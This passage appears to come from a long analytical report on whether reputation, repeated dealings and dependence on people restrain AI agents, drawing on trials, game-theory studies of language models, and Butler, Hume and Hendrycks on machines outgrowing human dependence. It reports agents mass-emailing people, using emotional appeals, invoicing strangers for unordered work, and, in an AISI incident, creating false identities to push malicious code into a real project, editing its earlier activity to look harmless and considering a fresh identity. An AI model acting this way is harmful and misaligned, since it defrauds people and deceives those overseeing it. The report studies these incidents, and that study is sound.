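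For comparison, Fast Company Middle East describes a simple agent built by Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford. Yue gave it a memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do, with no instruction to make money. The agent noted its limited resources, read philosophy papers, and emailed some of the people who wrote them, including Shevlin.

| Trial | Told to earn or grow? | Could it run out of what it needed to keep going? | Reported conduct |
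|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, August | Yes | No | Mass email; two of seven agents billed strangers |
| Bottleneck Labs, July | Yes | No | Mass email; rewarded testers for buying the app |
| iLands | Depended on the user | Yes, but new tokens would revive it | Mass email, some of it with emotional appeals |
| Yue's agent | No | Yes | Unsolicited emails to researchers |
| Running Unattended | Yes, within strict rules | Probably not | No misconduct in two days, by its own account |

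The worst conduct came from agents whose inference someone else paid for. They could have spent their last dollar and kept running. Perhaps they didn't know this, but the reasoning that Bottleneck Labs quotes is about getting messages past email limits, not staying in operation. So agents can behave badly without any threat to their survival.

The threat was mild even where it existed. When Tang published his figures, 173 of about 27,000 iLands agents had run out of tokens, and all of them could recover. Pip had more than two months left when it wrote to Shevlin. A model that has learned from human writing will readily describe a falling balance as a struggle to stay alive, which can pressure the reader whether or not anything is at stake for the agent. Menow's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail* reports that one agent even used an AI-generated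 picture of a child.

The instruction to make money explains more, but not everything, because all seven agents in the August trial had the same prompt and five of them sent no invoices. Models also behave very differently when they have to look after their own survival, as they did in simulated societies described by Fortune (2026). Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their society lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival. A model can also fail in business by being too obliging. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, and it lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

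The deadlines may have mattered as much as the prompts. Bottleneck Labs' agents had one day or three, and the July agent behaved worse as its time ran out. An agent close to its deadline has a low δ, like a roofer about to retire. The iLands agents, which could expect to run for months, bothered many people, but there are no reports of them invoicing people for unwanted work. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison only hints that deadlines mattered. To settle this, somebody would have to run the same model many times and change one thing at a time: who pays for the inference, what the prompt asks for and forbids, and when the trial ends. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, likewise suggests testing survival as a design constraint in controlled settings.

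If an agent really did fund itself, the two explanations would be largely the same, because needing to pay for every hour of running has much the same effect as a standing instruction to make money. Qu and colleagues fear that such an agent could drift into crime because it paid better than honest work, even if the agent's developer meant no harm. They think training in legal and ethical limits would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

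Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices before anyone paid, so we can't know from its trial whether fraud would have earned more than honest work. But Qwen's 50 invoices averaged $247, so one careless bookkeeper paying an average invoice would have covered about ten days' running costs for an agent at a dollar an hour. The agent would never have needed to deal with that person again.

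## What does an AI agent lose when people stop trusting it?

Suppose a bookkeeper had paid the invoice from Qwen's agent, realised a week later that her firm had ordered nothing, and told every bookkeeper she knew. If a local printer had cheated her like that, he might have lost work for years because of her warning. With an AI agent, it is hard to say whom she should warn people about. The agent that wrote the invoice stopped running when the trial ended, and other copies of the same model work for customers who have no complaint.

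The printer has one body, so people recognise him in the street. He also has one history, so a new landlord or employer will ask what he has been doing for the last ten years. If he moved to another town, he would lose his friends, his customers and his credit, which is largely why he protects his reputation.

The internet had made it much easier to start again under a new identity long before AI agents arrived. Changing one's identity in ordinary life may involve "national governments and cosmetic surgery", as Friedman and Resnick put it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), but online it takes a few keystrokes. They describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group drove her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and when last heard of she was in a third,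 where she said she was dying of AIDS. An AI agent can invent new identities much faster than she could, writing a dozen in a minute.

### What carries an agent's name?

People can recognise an agent by several things, and who suffers from a bad name depends on which of them people stop trusting.

| What people recognise | Who loses if they stop trusting it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
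| An account, such as an email address or a seller's profile | Whoever still uses the account | Often a few minutes' work |
| A cryptographic key | Whoever holds the key | Almost free |
| The model's brand | The developer, and perhaps every copy of the model | Hard, though a new version can have a new name |
| The operator's name | The operator | As hard as for any person or firm |

A single running copy may lose nothing in any of these cases, since it could send its invoices and stop running before the first complaint arrives. Its developer may lose customers for years. A bad reputation can restrain the agent itself only if it wants to keep doing something under the same name. Pip, the iLands agent that sold a description of being an AI, comes closer to this than most because it has a personality, a few customers and enough tokens for months. But Pip's owner could still create another agent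 under a different name.

Xu regards an agent's cryptographic key as the only basis for holding it accountable. He proposes "negative credentials", signed records of misconduct that would stay attached to the key. He would also let agents borrow money against a good record. But he wants agents to be able to create a key as soon as they start running, without anyone's permission, so an agent with a ruined record could create a new key. The record therefore restrains an agent only if other people treat an empty record nearly as badly as a bad one.

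### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick show that there is good reason for this suspicion of newcomers. In their model, many players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After every round, new players replace a fraction α of the existing ones. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but not who is using the name.

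If players have to keep their names, they can all cooperate by following a simple rule: cheat only those who broke the rule last time. If players can change names freely, the rule fails, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be trusted again. Players could instead agree that everyone will cheat forever once anyone cheats. In theory this keeps everyone honest, since a new name offers no escape, but one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

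A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player may cheat. This cheating happens often enough to make starting again as a newcomer unattractive. People who traded cards for the game Magic online had a similar custom. The trader without a reputation had to send his card first and hope the other would send one back.

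Dues are unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better if the population is large and players sometimes make mistakes. Established players must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to let established players take from newcomers, because they gain half of what the newcomers lose. The best average payoff per round is then about

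1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 if names are fixed. If players stay for an average of 20 rounds, distrust of newcomers costs them about 2.6% of what they could have had. If they stay for five, it costs about 11%. Agents that exist for only a job or two would push the cost up further, although the proof covers only values of α below 0.3.

### How much a new name must cost

The same idea fits into the repeated game from earlier, in which a cheat whose partners noticed had to live on his outside option. Now let him buy a new name in the next round at a cost F, and suppose that people treat the new name as well as they treated the old one. A player who cheats once gets T now and R in every later round, but has to pay F with probability d. His total is

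T + δR/(1 − δ) − d · δ · F.

An honest player gets R + δR/(1 − δ). The later rounds are worth the same to both, so honesty pays if

**T − R ≤ d · δ · F.**

If cheating earns an agent 2 more than cooperating (T − R = 2), the discount factor δ is 0.9, and people notice half of the cheating, then the cost of a new name, F, must be at least 4.4 to deter cheating. That is nearly one and a half times the 3 that an agent earns from a full round of cooperation. If people notice only a quarter of the cheating, F must be at least 8.9. If new names are free, agents have no reason to stop cheating even when people notice all of it.

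A long future also restrains a player much less once he can buy a new name. Smith's dealer, with δ at 0.99 and nowhere else to go, stayed honest when people noticed one fraud in a hundred. If he can buy a new name for 4.4, he never loses more than that, however long he means to trade, and people have to notice nearly half his frauds to keep him honest. By comparison, a roofer with δ at 0.9 who can never change his name behaves as though a new one cost 20.

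Customers can impose this loss by giving newcomers less valuable work. If every newcomer gets work worth 1 a round instead of 3, three such rounds are enough to make up the 4.4. A fee is simpler, but Friedman and Resnick point out that rich players hardly feel a fee that keeps poor ones out. A $50 fee would stop an iLands agent that has spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, but not a well-funded fraudster. A *bond*, a deposit that the player forfeits for misconduct, avoids punishing honest players like this, but somebody has to judge the misconduct. Friedman and Resnick also suggest certificates that each person can obtain only once. An issuer can count people, but before it could certify agents it would have to decide what counts as one agent.

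### Good names for a few cents

A standard called ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, lets anyone register an agent on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and lets other users rate the agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues examined the registers on three blockchains up to mid-May. They found more than 170,000 agents, but no more than 15% of those on any one blockchain had both a valid description and a working service. The owner of an identity can also transfer it, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

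Posting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on the most expensive blockchain and about a quarter of a cent on the cheapest. One top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, which Xiong and colleagues consider a reasonable threshold for trust. If registering a new name cost ten times as much as a rating on the most expensive blockchain, F would be about 60 cents. With the same chance of fraud being noticed and the same weight on the future as before, that would deter only frauds worth less than about 27 cents.

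Ruining a reputation costs as little as faking one, so an honest agent may lose its reputation because a competitor spent a few cents. If honesty does not protect an agent's reputation, the fear of losing it gives the agent little reason to be honest. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently taking part in coordinated campaigns. When they removed those reviewers' ratings on the two cheaper blockchains, more than three-quarters of the rated agents had no ratings left.

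The registers have kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 identities by October and proposes a system that would not rely on ratings. Each agent would extend a limited amount of trust to agents it knows, and could pay a stranger only if a chain of these links had enough unused trust to cover the payment. If honest agents had extended a total of $20 of trust to a cheat and his fake identities, he could add ten thousand more identities and still put no more than $20 at risk. A complaint would permanently use up the trust behind that payment. A new seller could pay a fee for a first link, and this fee is F again. The design mainly limits how much a cheat can take, so cheating might still be worthwhile for him.

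### The maintainer who refused

Anyone may read and reuse the code of an open-source software project, and strangers can often suggest changes. A *maintainer* decides which to accept. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a computer security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

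The agent needed the maintainer's approval and did not get it, so the people an agent deals with can still stop it even if it can easily get new names. The invented supporters didn't help because the maintainer judged the code itself. But the risk of refusal had not stopped the agent from trying, and when its name began to look suspicious, it thought about getting another. It could also have tried a different maintainer or another project. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

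AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI does not yet know whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it took the maintainer for part of the test, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

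One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A person who trusted one of those accounts would have been trusting whichever agent used it next.

### Hiring people, or doing without them

The maintainer could refuse because the agent had to show what it wanted approved. An agent that hires people for small jobs may not have to show them much. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, invites agents to hire people for tasks the agents cannot do, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an artist who tried out the site by paying someone in Budapest $70 to hold a sign for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job." Another customer paid someone €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it, without explaining why.

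The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the jobs. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 of the jobs and found that 87% were labeled "human" and only 72 had an agent or bot label, though nobody had verified the labels. Two rival sites had almost no jobs. Agents that hire people on their own initiative therefore still seem rare.

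Workers may be unable to tell when an AI agent is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. The site labelled the poster of all 99 as human. The median pay was $25 and the median number of applications was 29, so a worker who turned a job down because of doubts would typically leave 28 other applicants. Some of the jobs involved opening accounts for someone else to use or posing as another person.

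Workers see only their own task and may not know what it is for. If a fraud is split into ten innocent-looking errands for ten strangers, perhaps none of them will know enough to refuse or report it. Customers required workers to prove their identity in 31% of the listings that YeckehZaare examined. An agent can use a free name, so it risks less than a worker whose name is hard to replace.

An agent may also buy what it needs from other agents. Zhang and colleagues report that x402, a payment system for software, handled more than 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026. We can't tell from that number how much the agents spent or how many people were still supervising them. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which a contractor agent takes bids from worker agents, picks one, evaluates its work and pays it. The 234 tasks include looking up data and some professional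 work, and none of them needs a human seller.

Agents can already replace some human suppliers of data and code. They cannot yet replace the person who collects a parcel, and almost half of the jobs in YeckehZaare's sample required somebody to act in the physical world. Agents also still need human approval in places such as the maintainer's project, and much of their money comes from people. Other agents could in principle be stricter partners than people, since they can check a seller's record before every purchase without getting bored. But checking won't make cheating more expensive if the agents rely on ratings that anyone can fake for a few cents.

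### One copy's disgrace

An agent can also have far more to lose than a person. It leaves *logs*, step-by-step records of what it did and often of its reasoning, so investigators can search its past more thoroughly than any employer could search a clerk's. After its security alert, AISI stopped every run of the test within an hour. It then used software and human experts to review the logs of all 122 runs, and found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

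The penalty can also reach far beyond the copy that misbehaved. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models, so copies that had done nothing wrong became unavailable too. When a roofer cheats, people may wonder about his brother, but they don't stop hiring everyone trained by the same master. Copies of a model have much more in common than that, so it is reasonable to suspect that the others would do the same thing in the same situation.

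A *lineage* is all the running copies of one model. If a lineage has 10,000 members and one is caught cheating, customers trust the model a little less and each copy loses 0.25 a round. When a single player risked only that much, people had to notice 89% of its cheating to deter it. But if a copy cared about the losses of all 10,000 as much as its own, a chance of about one in 11,000 of being caught would deter it.

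What a copy of a model loses when people stop trusting the model depends on what the copy cares about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes helped one another, but they showed no sign of caring about the model's reputation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends that researchers test, among other properties, whether an agent assumes that its reputation will matter. Even a copy that cared about the model's reputation might protect it by hiding what other copies had done, much as the friends of a trader in Palermo insisted that he was not at fault.

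The developer has to worry about its model's reputation, and it can train every copy to behave better. This may be the most useful effect of copies sharing a name, but it restrains the developer only to the extent that customers are able and willing to leave. A developer can also respond, as Anthropic and OpenAI could here, that customers never had access to the version that misbehaved.

The logs help only those who can read them. AISI could trace the attack because it was running the agent and had its logs. The maintainer had only the code and a few accounts to go by, and the agent could have replaced those accounts that afternoon.

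## Do AI models behave better when they expect to meet again?

Pip, the iLands agent with a few paying customers, would gain something by keeping them happy, but present models may or may not act on that kind of reason. A roofer worries about his customers without having studied repeated games, but a model that can explain the theory may still ignore it when it has to choose. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, because the experimenter can decide whether the players will meet again.

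### The partner who cheated once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. The prompt included the number of rounds. In each round, two players who cooperated earned 8 points each, and two who cheated earned 5 each. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 10 and the other player earned 0.

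GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself, and with a program that always cooperated. When another program cheated in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cheated it in all nine remaining rounds. This earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving the program. It kept cheating when Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game. But it began to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

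GPT-4 was therefore quick to punish, but it is less clear that the threat of punishment kept it from cheating. It did not cheat the faithful partner even in round ten, when cheating would have earned it more points and nobody could retaliate.

Other early studies also found models to be friendlier than self-interest required. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reported that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found them both generous and ready to retaliate. Their generosity is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-4 was unforgiving, but the studies used different models and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

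### Same partner, new partner

Comparing the same models in one-off and repeated games is more informative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the *traveller's dilemma*, in which two players each name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. They prompted every model to maximise its own points. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw what had happened in the previous three rounds.

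On the scale below, 0% means that the players earned what they would if everyone cheated, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, who sees the player's recent record | 32% |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners added | 23% |
| A mediator plays for those who let it | 70% |
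| Contracts with payments | 80% |

In a single round, the recent models cheated almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, but Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models cheat in a single round whether or not they reason first. Since the models were told to earn points, and cheating earns the most points in a single round, these results are little evidence of what the models would do without an assigned goal.

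The rise from 7% to 59% is good evidence that repetition changes what models do, because the models and the instruction stayed the same. Their written reasoning also fits this, since they mostly justified cooperation as the way to earn more for themselves, as Adam Smith's dealer would have.

The models were less sensitive to how long the game was likely to last. When Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma at 70%, 80% or 90%, cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed, and they report that Pal and colleagues (2026) had found the same. Cheating a cooperator earned 3 in this game, mutual cooperation 2 and mutual cheating 1, so by the inequality for repeated games, cooperation pays when the chance of another round is 50% or more. A player who calculated perfectly would have cooperated in all three versions, so these results do not show that the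 models ignore the future. A fair test would have to include a lower chance, such as 30%.

The results with changing partners are harder to excuse, because a *lower* chance of another round went with slightly more cooperation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models also cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Friedman and Resnick would have newcomers treated worse than players with a good record. These models did the reverse, so a cheat among them would have had good reason to come back under a new name.

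Contracts and mediators worked better because they depend less on the future, or not at all. Suppose two players agree that anyone who cheats a cooperator must give that player 2 points. Cheating then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, even if the players never meet again. The models proposed such contracts themselves, voted on them and usually accepted the winner. The software enforced the penalty in the experiment, but elsewhere somebody must have the power to enforce it, so a contract is closer to law than to mutual dependence.

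Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. With a single round, cooperation fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain. With fixed partners, it rose from 59% to 99%, because models that fell into mutual cheating earned less and lost their users. If operators choose agents this way and keep dealing with the same firms, competition may favour agents that can sustain cooperation, even though no individual agent is motivated by the risk of losing customers.

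### The last round

A player that cooperates only because it expects more rounds should cheat in the last one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long, and told the models how many rounds there would be. People in such games typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

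| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | In round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine, but never in round ten, the last round. The reasoning of the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then turned to strategy and defection. This restraint came almost entirely from dependence on the other player, which ended with the final round.

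Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have had some other reason to cooperate. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation in itself, but allows that it may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. Judging by its other figures, it seems to have treated the last round like any other. If it cooperated at its usual rates, 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one cheated, it would reach 57% in round ten if about three-fifths of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Either way, a partner could rely on it at the end of a contract, but not on Gemini 3 Pro.

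GPT-5 Nano cheated from the start and barely responded to its partners' moves. It cooperated 1.5% of the time overall, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once in each combination, while smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played against one another.

Changes between model generations may matter more to anyone who deals with agents. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. A courier who has learned to trust the furniture shop's agent may find that it behaves very differently after an upgrade he wasn't told about.

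### Telling a model about the future

Some experiments change only what the prompt says about later rounds. *Coopshift* (2026) describes one in which models received identical scripted records of earlier play and made a single decision in round 41. Half the prompts said the game would end after that round. The others gave a 99% chance of another round, said the move would be revealed in later rounds, and told the model to maximise its points in the long run.

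Promising models more rounds raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the game and the model's stage of training. On average, models that expected more rounds took better care of a shared resource, undercut each other more in the traveller's dilemma, and gave about the same in a public-goods game. But the prompt with more rounds also differed in other ways, including an instruction to maximise points, and models may have undercut their partners because of that instruction rather than because they expected to play again.

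Gossip raises cooperation in some models too. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a donation game, in which players change partners and can give something up to benefit another player. With public gossip and no fixed end, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated every time, but Llama 4 Maverick only 17% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 4% of the time when the game had a known end and 23% when it did not. In one game, it reasoned that the immediate payoff was best because its choice would bring no later punishment or reward.

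Yet better information about the past does not always help models as it helped the people in the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall makes models less willing to cooperate, and Tewolde and colleagues found that their reputation systems worked slightly worse when players saw more of the past. A longer record may give a model more past offences to retaliate against. But when two Llama models in *The Memory Curse* answered without reasoning first, they cooperated in practically every round of a prisoner's dilemma, whether they could see no earlier rounds or eighty. Their partners' ability to remember therefore cannot explain their cooperation.

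*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) likewise found that changing partners did little to reduce cooperation in several small models over 100 rounds. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were small and old, the prompt told them to act as a human, and each seems to have played each version only once. The larger models in *CoopEval* lost about half of their cooperative gains when partners changed, much closer to the human result.

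### How people treat machines

Mutual dependence also requires people to reciprocate. In nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people were ready to exploit cooperative machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favour. They describe a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots got people to cooperate more than human partners did, but lost that advantage once people learned that their partners were bots.

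*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) complicates this. In this laboratory study, people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The first version of the paper, in March, compared 126 people who played the AI with 108 who had played other humans in an earlier experiment. It concluded that people cooperated with the AI at high rates without trusting it as they trust each other, and relied on rules such as cooperating until the partner cheats. But in the earlier experiment, each move had a one-in-ten chance of registering as its opposite. This gave those players a good reason, absent in the games against the AI, to forgive apparent cheating.

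Anwar and Georgalos then ran human pairs of their own, along with a version without chat, which brought the total to 234 participants. The comparison came out differently:

| Partner and conversation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69.0% |

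When people could chat with their partner before every round, they appeared to cooperate unconditionally more often with the AI than with other people, and to play *tit-for-tat* (copying the partner's last move) much less often. But Anwar and Georgalos estimate that with only one chat per game, more than half of the participants would have stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal by the AI.

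The 14-percentage-point advantage over human pairs may not mean that people treated the AI any better. GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating, which makes it easier for both sides to cooperate in the same round. If people cooperated 83% of the time with any partner, and partners chose independently, two people would both cooperate 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), which is the rate the study found for human pairs. But partners in a repeated game respond to each other, so the match is partly luck. The human pairs also played at a different university and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120.

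The games without chat look more like people exploiting the model. GPT-5.2 began at least 98% of them by cooperating, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. About two in five people seem to have always cheated, a strategy that a single conversation almost eliminated. There were no human pairs without chat to compare, so people might have treated a silent human just as badly.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign of a bias against machines in groups. In their ten-round public-goods game, 236 people played in groups of three with a fourth player, always a simple program, which the screen labelled as either a human or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, and any effect on contributions was probably smaller than 5% of what players had available to give. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not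 tell what the fourth player had done. Free-riding on the program also meant free-riding on two other people, whereas a customer can cheat a shop's agent without harming bystanders.

If people cheat agents more readily than they cheat one another, agents have less to lose by cheating people. With the usual payoffs, a player with nowhere else to go stays honest if others notice one fraud in nine. If half of his partners would cheat him whatever he did, others would have to notice one in three to keep him honest. An agent programmed to stay polite and keep cooperating whatever its customers do also puts no pressure on them to be honest.

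### Why points are a poor substitute for needs

Models' training text includes a great deal about these games. Most experimenters disguise the prisoner's dilemma by calling the choices J and F, or blue and yellow, but anyone who knows the game can still recognize it from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its simplicity or its frequency in training text may explain this. A model can repeat the textbook answer in this game and still fail to recognize the same problem in a dispute over a late delivery.

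Small details of the prompt can also change what a result means. In one repeated game, models cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through round 15. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which had judged the models' play by the right strategy for a game with a known end. Nobody had told the models when the game would end, so cooperating could have been sensible.

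A more serious limitation is that the models did not need the points. A person playing for 25 cents does not need the money much either, but he brings habits he formed among people he did need. A model with a low score loses nothing it can use later, and it pursues points only because the prompt tells it to. The experiments therefore show that many models can work out when keeping a partner is the best way to follow an instruction to earn points, but not that a model would keep one to protect its own supplies.

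The games also make restraint easier than it would be in ordinary business. A player usually can't hide a move from its partner, leave for another partner or return under a new name. In the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, real agents tried some of these things.

### A longer test

A better test would give the agent a long task and make its later resources depend on people or firms it can cheat now. Suppose an agent manages a small workshop's orders for sixty days. It buys timber on credit from four suppliers, and the credit it gets next month depends on whether they still trust it. On day ten, a supplier delivers 100 boards but bills for 80. Paying for only 80 would save money immediately. The prompt would ask the agent to fill the orders, without mentioning reputation, games or points.

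The experimenter could then change one circumstance at a time: whether the supplier would count its stock and find the error, whether the agent would need that supplier again in a fortnight or never, and whether a rival offered timber on the same terms. If the agent corrected the bill only when it expected to need the supplier and the supplier was likely to notice, dependence would be restraining it. If it corrected the bill in every version, the reason would be something else, perhaps its training. An agent that needed the supplier, noticed the mistake and kept quiet anyway would be the most worrying, so the experimenter would also have to check whether the agent had noticed.

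The timber shortage would have to leave the agent unable to do its work later. Some runs should put the chance to cheat on day 58, since an agent like Gemini 3 Pro might behave well until then. The records should also show whether the agent tried to hide the error, for instance by falsifying the delivery note.

Such a test would need about 200 runs of each version to detect a fall in cheating from 20% to 10% with reasonable confidence, whereas the August trial with real money ran each model once. That many runs would be expensive with today's best models, but a simulated supplier can cheaply play the same part hundreds of times, as long as the agent does not realise that the timber isn't real.

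## Would lasting dependence on people make AI systems treat them well?

The agent in the timber test would need its suppliers for sixty days at most. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines that would need people for much longer. In "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he predicted that machines would one day rule people as people rule horses and dogs, and that they would rule kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". The letter is reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*.

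Depending on someone gives a person a reason to keep them alive and working, but a reason to treat them well only if they can work less, or leave, when treated badly. Butler thought that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep very kindly on the whole, and even that eating meat had made animals happier. The treatment of hens in battery cages casts doubt on this. A farmer needs eggs, but he can replace any one hen, and hens can't choose to stop laying when he treats them badly. Slave owners likewise lived off the labour of people they beat and sold, because they could get the work by force, without the workers' goodwill.

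Butler thought machines would need people for the survival of their kind only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022). The thought of kind masters didn't console him much either. Later in the letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full, he demands "war to the death" against machines of every sort, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

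A century earlier, David Hume considered what happens to the weaker side. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however much we provoked them. Hume thinks humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. Our dealings with them would not be society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures could obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position, so they could be very useful to their masters without being protected by their usefulness.

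If AI systems became much more powerful than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures. The machines might still treat them gently, but only out of benevolence. Hume's example is discouraging, since he says that superiority over American Indians tempted Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity.

### Hendrycks and his critics

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. He argues that AI systems vary, that firms copy the successful ones, and that systems with fewer ethical constraints are often more successful. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

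Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that made people cooperative could also make AI cooperative. People help those who will return the favour, or help in order to be known as helpful, but both motives require that other people have something useful to offer. He thinks such reciprocity might make sense for AI systems about as capable as a human. Far more capable systems would gain little from us and would do better to cooperate with each other, just as people cooperate with people and rarely with ravens. Animals also favour their relatives, but kinship would not lead AI systems to favour us, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. People would lack the "similarity, equality, and mutual interdependence" that makes cooperation worthwhile.

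This argument is stronger for superhuman AI than for agents of ordinary ability, which still need operators, hosts and customers. Even for superhuman AI, it depends on which systems people choose to copy. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution. He points out that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that few people want ruthless assistants. People could also write contracts that reward good work, as employers do, and stop investing in systems that shirk. Cowen also complains that Hendrycks relies on verbal arguments where economists and biologists would build a model.

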